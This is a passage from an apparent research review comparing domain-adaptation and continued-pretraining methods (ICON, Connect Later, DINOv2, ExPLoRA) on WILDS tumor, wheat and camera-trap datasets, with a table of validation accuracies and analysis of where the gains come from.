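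Okapi, which Bartlett and colleagues published in 2022, scored higher than ICON on CivilComments, but the results table in the 2023 ICON paper doesn't include it. In 2024, Connect Later used targeted augmentations to outscore ICON on both WILDS datasets that Qu and Xie tested.

Khanna and colleagues compared ExPLoRA, their method of continued pretraining, with leaderboard entries that use unlabeled data. For tumors, they used unlabeled patches from the training hospitals. These are their validation accuracies:

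| Method | Unlabeled slides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | yes | 90.1 |
| Connect Later | yes | 93.9 |
| DINOv2, frozen, with a new final layer | no | 93.3 |
| ExPLoRA, frozen, with a new final layer | yes | 94.4 |

DINOv2, which had learned from everyday photos, beat ICON by 3.2 points without any unlabeled slides. Continued pretraining on slides added another 1.1 points. The starting model therefore accounts for most of ExPLoRA's lead over ICON.

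The starting model and the detector around it mattered even more for wheat, where ICON scored 68.9 on the validation data, DINOv2 82.3 and ExPLoRA 82.7. ExPLoRA's extra pretraining used the training photos, so its 0.4-point gain over DINOv2 doesn't show whether unlabeled photos from new fields help. With MAE as the starting model, the same procedure lowered the score from 82.5 to 79.3.

For camera traps, Khanna and colleagues tried continued pretraining on the 819,120 extra photos and on the much smaller training set, which gave better results. Continued pretraining on the training set raised accuracy from 67.1% to 68.1% when they then adapted the network to the labels, but lowered it from 66.0% to 63.0% when they froze the network and trained only a final layer.
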